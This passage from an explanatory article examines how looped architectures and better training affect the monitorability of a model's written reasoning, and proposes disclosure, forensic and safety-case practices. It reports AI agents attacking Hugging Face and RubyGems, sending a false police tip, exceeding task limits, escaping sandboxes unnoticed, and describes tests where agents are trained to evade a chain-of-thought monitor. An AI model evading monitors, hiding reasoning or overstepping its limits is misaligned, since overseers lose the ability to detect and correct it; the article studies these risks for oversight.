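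A third test, from September 2026, avoids the contamination problem by generating its problems randomly, so memorized answers can't explain the results. The model receives starting values for several variables and a list of calculations, and has to give one final value without writing anything first. For example, if a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and the calculations are b = b − d, d = a + 1 and b = b − c, the final value of b is 4. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could.

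### Is the cause better training or looping?

OpenAI and Raschka attribute the decline in monitorability mainly to more capable models and to the way developers train them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on chains of thought:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and this makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
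- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

None of these depends on looping. The last is the most important for Astra's unwritten reasoning. OpenAI trained its models on the results of their reasoning without judging the reasoning itself, so that training would not directly reward hiding anything there. But this could only reveal the part of a model's ability that depends on the chain of thought, and that part shrinks as the model becomes able to do more without it.

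Raschka makes a similar argument about length. Astra reaches the same accuracy as Sol with fewer tokens, perhaps only because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable. However, in tests by Guan and colleagues, smaller models that write more were often easier to monitor, so Sol may be harder to monitor than Luna. Monitoring may therefore have become harder, even though Raschka's comparison is a good reason to doubt that looping is the cause.

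Critics see looping as a direct way to give a model more room for unwritten steps. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If training is the main cause | If looping is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | Equally capable models without loops make similar gains | Models without loops fall well behind |
| Kind of task | Astra improves on questions of knowledge as well as long calculations | Astra improves most where each step needs the result of the last |
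| Astra with fewer loops | It keeps most of its gains | It loses most of its gains |

Other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, have also improved at unwritten reasoning. This would support the training explanation if Mythos 5.2 has no loops, but outsiders don't know whether it has them.

Astra's results only partly match what would be expected from looping. In the independent test, it scored 100% on following chains of up to ten lookups, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, which is consistent with looping. But scores also rose from 64% to 89% on graduate-level science questions, which depend heavily on knowledge, and only from 25% to 31% on sudoku, which requires many dependent steps. Raschka describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much a model had memorized, so looping alone probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

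The random calculations are the critics' best evidence, because a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth handled lists seven times as long. The tester then noticed that Astra could sometimes use statistical tricks to predict the result without doing every step. New versions of the test removed the most obvious tricks by using only swaps between variables, or a mix of addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse, but Astra still led the others by about a factor of three.

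Even these versions don't measure depth directly. Swapping a with b and then b with c is the same as a single rearrangement of the three variables. A model can combine neighboring swaps like this before it knows any of the values, so eight swaps need only three rounds, as with the parallel additions described earlier. Better training could teach a model to do this without adding layers. The test does show that the depth Pachocki cited is a poor guide to how long a silent calculation a model can do.

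Pachocki's figure also doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or for a whole response, which matters if Astra uses loops. If loops share their stored results, as Huginn's developers proposed, hidden computation can grow with the length of the text even though the depth for each token stays the same. Nothing public shows that OpenAI uses this kind of storage. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can conceal long reasoning in unrelated text, a finding that would be surprising if the model could freely use such storage.

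Rough calculations also leave it unclear how much looping could contribute. In the research model from Thinking Machines Lab, going from one loop to three multiplied the time horizon without written reasoning by about 2.3. A similar effect in Astra would explain only a small part of the 8.6-fold difference that AISI measured. But an uncertain estimate from open-weight models suggests that this horizon doubles with each 30% increase in the number of layers. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply it by about six. This may overstate the effect of depth, because deeper models usually differ in other ways too. In addition, Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, while AISI compared it with Sol.

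OpenAI's evidence is more direct, but it doesn't fully rule out looping as a cause. OpenAI is "quite confident" that Astra's greater control over its reasoning is "not differentially due to any architectural changes", and fairly confident that it didn't apply significant direct pressure to the chain of thought during training. It saw controllability rise especially during reinforcement learning. But the statement about architecture concerns controllability, not how much Astra can do without writing. OpenAI also found that the two are correlated, so an architectural change that improved unwritten reasoning might still indirectly affect controllability.

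In OpenAI's November study, models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase controllability. This supports Pachocki's emphasis on training, although the gains from some architectural changes show that architecture can matter too.

To separate the effects of looping and better pretraining in Astra, a researcher would need to run it with different numbers of loops, or compare it with a model trained on the same data without loops. Only OpenAI can do that. Outsiders can compare Astra with Sol, but the two may differ in data, size, reinforcement learning and architecture. Developers could recover much of the lost ability to monitor reasoning by limiting loops if looping is the main cause, but if it is better pretraining, every stronger model will probably have the same problem,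 even without loops.

### The worry about precedent

Several experts Kahn interviewed or quoted worried less about Astra itself than about what other companies would do next. If OpenAI made looping normal, competitors might adopt it and go further, until models did most of their reasoning out of sight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that the concern would remain even if OpenAI went no further. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI would be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" if the report was true. Hashim describes the same view as wanting a firm norm against companies giving up monitorability for better performance, however small the step.

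Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network gave a practical reason for such a norm. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened.

Looping may be easier to extend than ordinary depth. To make an ordinary model deeper, a developer has to add layers and spend compute on them throughout training. A looped model can train mostly with few loops and run with more later, as Huginn did with up to 64. Releasing a model with few loops therefore limits later versions less than releasing one with few layers would. But published models show little sign so far of a race toward more loops. Ouro uses four, Inkling 2 Mini three and Nanbeige4.2-3B two. Competition might change this if someone finds a way to make many loops worthwhile.

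Pachocki also worried about a race, but expected a different cause. Pachocki's reply to The Information began by expressing the wish to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If rival companies believe that OpenAI has given up readable reasoning for better performance, they may do the same, even if the belief is false. As Constantin points out in a headline, Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo had all signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity. They still agree that such monitoring is worth protecting, but disagree about whether a limit on depth is enough to protect it. OpenAI hasn't published the details others would need to judge.

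## What developers should disclose, and what may be claimed

OpenAI said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but GPT-4's depth isn't public, so outsiders learned only how the two models compare. Eight days later, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what AI companies could publish instead. From such disclosures, outsiders could learn how much room a model has for unwritten reasoning, but not whether any particular answer is sound. A label such as "verified reasoning" can do harm by implying that the answer is sound.

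### Reporting how much a model could do without writing

Redwood asks companies to report their models' opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. Each company would also publish its method for measuring depth and apply it to open-weight models, so it could state its own models' depth as a multiple of a known model's.

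Reporting a multiple keeps much of the design secret. The 60-layer model discussed earlier has a depth of 5,340. Running its layers twice and doubling the number of layers both give 10,680, so a company with either design would report a multiple of 2, and competitors couldn't tell which it had built. If the company kept the 60 layers, without loops, but passed the final hidden state to the next token, the multiple would be about 1,000 after 1,000 tokens. Outsiders would then know that long computations could bypass the text. Pachocki's figure doesn't show whether that is true of Astra.

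Measuring depth can miss hidden communication between AI agents. If one agent receives part of another's attention cache, information could pass between them without ever appearing as text, and with little increase in depth. Redwood therefore also wants to know whether agents communicate or store shared memories in hidden states.

Companies could also compare a new method's effect on a model's overall ability with its effect on the model's ability without written reasoning. Suppose the score without written reasoning has usually risen by half a point for each point of overall improvement. If a new architecture adds 10 points overall, the trend predicts a gain of 5 points without written reasoning, so a gain of 9 would stand out.

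Outside evaluators would verify the reports. Redwood thinks the evaluators might not need to see the architecture if they could interview employees and employees had a way to report false statements to them. This would protect trade secrets, but it is a weaker check than recalculating the depth from the design, because it would expose a false figure only if someone who knew the truth was willing to speak.

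Redwood also asks companies to share evidence about monitorability regularly, for example every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. In one suggested test, an agent is given an ordinary task and a malicious side task, and tries to complete the side task without alerting a monitor that reads its chain of thought. Testers would begin with a simple instruction to avoid the monitor, then improve the prompt, then train the agent to evade the monitor. Catching the agent after this training is much stronger evidence of monitorability than catching it after a simple prompt.

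Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow much more hidden reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies these architectures, what evidence would show that such an architecture is still monitorable, and how much monitorability the company would give up for performance. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much research compute and how many researchers companies devote to such designs.

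Redwood acknowledges that this would reveal some intellectual property, but considers it strongly in the public interest. Even with redactions, competitors could infer from research spending figures where a company expects progress. Disclosure could also encourage imitation if a very successful model turned out to have a very large depth. But rumors can also encourage imitation, as Pachocki feared in Astra's case, and a verified figure could at least correct a false rumor.

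The proposal doesn't list any company that has agreed to it, and I don't know whether any has since. OpenAI's November study of monitorability resembles part of the evidence Redwood asks for. OpenAI also promised additional monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). But outsiders don't learn about the architecture from the developer's own monitoring.

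Independent evaluators working inside a developer could verify such reports. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes this arrangement for testing a developer's safety claims, including whether its monitors cover all internal uses of its models, and mentions a first pilot announced with OpenAI. Governments could eventually require something similar, but the UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

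### What investigators lose without a readable record

Readable records also matter after something goes wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) describe incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems, and Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that developers must not gain capabilities in ways that make their systems harder for people to scrutinize.

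In the case of the false police tip, a log of the agent's actions would show what it sent and when. The log might not show whether the agent mistook the police department for part of a test, followed an instruction hidden in a web page, or pursued a goal it had acquired in training. A readable record of the agent's reasoning could help distinguish these causes, each of which would need a different remedy.

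A court deciding whether the developer had been careless might also ask whether any text that the developer's monitors could have read contained warning signs. If the decisive reasoning happened in hidden states, the developer could truthfully reply that nobody could have read it. A less readable design might then make the developer harder to hold responsible, unless the court treated choosing that design as careless in itself.

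A chain of thought shouldn't be treated as a reliable account of why a model acted, because models often leave out what influenced them. But it can provide leads that the model's actions don't, as when AISI found that Astra had considered the limits of its task before exceeding them.

If the developer keeps the model's weights, the software, any random starting state and all the text the agent read and wrote, an investigator can rerun the model and recreate its hidden states, apart from small numerical differences. They can test an explanation by probing those states or changing individual ones. This is slower and less certain than reading a sentence, and it is impossible if the developer has deleted those records.

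*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The Illinois law also requires an annual independent audit. Independent researchers discovered the May attack on RubyGems only much later, so evidence may have to survive for months before anyone knows to ask for it.

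### When dangerous work needs no writing

Developers also rely on readable reasoning before they deploy a model. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, builds such an argument from two claims:

- Without its chain of thought, the model can't carry out the dangerous task.
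- If the model uses its chain of thought to make the task possible, a monitor will detect this.

The argument requires that every way for the model to cause the dangerous outcome either be beyond its abilities or involve writing text that the monitor understands. The chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful in every respect, so the model may write irrelevant steps or do harmless work in its hidden states.

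Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous plans that a model writes out, but one dangerous plan in ten is never written out. The monitor will miss 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 14.5% of all dangerous plans. Even a perfect text monitor would miss 10%, so improving the monitor can't fix a safety argument that depends on every dangerous plan being written out.

A developer can test the first claim by giving the model dangerous tasks while preventing it from writing intermediate steps, including in the answer itself. Tests of a looped model should use at least as many loops as the deployed model will, because extra loops can let a model do more without writing intermediate steps. A test with four loops is therefore weak evidence about the same model with eight.

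The first claim may still hold for some dangerous tasks, even though AISI found that Astra can silently solve mathematics problems of about 40 minutes. Planning a theft of the model's own weights, for example, may take much longer or require different skills. But AISI's estimate is for problems that Astra solves half the time, and even occasional silent success at a catastrophic task would invalidate the claim. Developers therefore have to test models on the dangerous tasks directly, with a success threshold far below 50%.

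Schulz allows for models that reason in hidden states if another system can translate those states into text that people can monitor. The safety argument then depends on the translation, which would have to pass the tests described earlier for a transcript and work even when the model is trying to evade it.

### Should developers avoid looped architectures?

If loops weaken this kind of safety argument, developers could agree not to use them. They would give up a way to improve performance without storing more weights, and a company that did so alone might lose customers to competitors that still used loops.

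A ban on loops would also restrict some models with little hidden depth and allow deeper ones. For example, it would restrict Nanbeige4.2-3B, which has an effective depth of only 44, but not an ordinary model with 100 layers. A limit on opaque serial depth would be more consistent, but better pretraining could still improve unwritten reasoning, and the text the limit protected would still be incomplete.

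Monitorability may also conflict with other safety methods. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the ability to monitor written reasoning a significant but fragile opportunity. But it accepts that training the reasoning process directly might be safer, even if that makes the text harder to monitor.

Opponents of a ban can also point to other ways of monitoring models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's "actions, outputs, and other available evidence" to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. By this definition, a model that writes little could still be monitorable if other evidence showed what it was doing.

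OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on hidden states, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability improved when they asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the model's written reasoning about them. A looped model that writes text could answer such questions too.

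In the earlier example, the text monitor missed 14.5% of the dangerous plans. If a second monitor caught half of these from the model's actions, 7.25% would go undetected. But plans that are missing from the text may also be harder to detect from actions. Redwood points out that an agent able to reason freely in its hidden states might use that reasoning to choose less conspicuous actions.

Action monitors have recently missed more sandbox escapes in AISI's tests. 凤凰网 reports that researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate for models tested earlier was below 15%. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes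 that required the most complex actions, so it was still useful.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how well people can oversee AI systems. It concludes that written reasoning is currently the most informative signal and that monitoring actions provides only a minimum level of oversight. Simple probes are starting to be used in production, but methods that examine hidden states aren't mature enough to make up for oversight lost elsewhere.

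This is a good reason for caution about large increases in hidden depth, with or without loops. Redwood proposes that companies test designs that might be harder to monitor and then publish the results, which fits the evidence better than a ban would. The proposal covers research prototypes partly because abandoning a bad design is easier early in its development. Korbak and colleagues likewise recommend considering monitorability in development decisions.

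### How a false label could cause harm

The following scenarios are hypothetical. In each, a company describes its model's output as "verified reasoning" because the model ran eight loops and its answer stopped changing. Nothing outside the model has checked the answer or the computation.

Calling a model's output "verified reasoning" can lead users to skip checks that work. Suppose a builder asks the model how much material to order, and 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The builder's own calculations usually catch 45 of these errors. If the builder trusts the label and stops calculating, all 50 go uncaught, even though the model is no worse than before. An answer that stops changing as the model loops is a poor substitute for that check, since Huginn often settled on wrong answers.

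**An auditor accepts a transcript as a log.** An AI agent makes a payment of 12,000 euros, although its limit is 10,000 dollars. The company gives the auditor a transcript with the lines "check the limit" and "payment is within the limit". A verbalizer generated these lines afterward from the model's hidden states, and it may have produced a typical description of a payment check. The auditor records that the agent checked the limit and investigates no further. If the agent actually ignored the limit, it could do so again.

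A log would record details such as the payment request and the limit in force at the time. Before relying on the transcript, the auditor should ask for the log, find out how the company generated the transcript, and have someone test whether the text changes when the hidden state changes.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Suppose a company uses a looped model to screen job applicants and shows a reviewer a generated transcript for each decision. A regulator might count this review as human oversight. But if the transcript gives a plausible but false reason for rejecting someone, the reviewer may approve the decision without seeing the evidence against it.

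The World Economic Forum also warns that AI is taking over the practice that keeps people skilled enough to oversee it. A reviewer who no longer assesses applicants independently may get worse at noticing a bad explanation. If the regulator accepts this arrangement, the mistake could affect every employer that uses the system, and the company would have less reason to pay for a better check.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

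A company could avoid these problems by describing what it did and claiming no more than that supports.

| Statement | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| "The model ran 8 loops" | The model applied its repeated layers eight times for each token | That each loop was a reasoning step, or that the later loops improved the answer |
| "This word was decodable at loop 3" | A particular readout could recover the word from that hidden state | That the model used the word, or that it first computed it in loop 3 |
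| "Changing this state changed the answer" | The state can affect the answer on the tested inputs | That a description of the state is complete, or that the original answer was right |
| "The answer was independently checked" | The answer passed a check that didn't depend on the model's confidence | That the hidden computation was sound, or that the next answer will be right |

The third statement is stronger if the answer changes as predicted, because an unpredicted change might mean only that the researcher disrupted the model.

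The fourth statement depends on what the check covers. A calculator, for example, can't verify that the user asked the right question. A company should name the check. A label for an arithmetic answer could read, "A calculator confirmed the result, but nobody checked the model's hidden computation."
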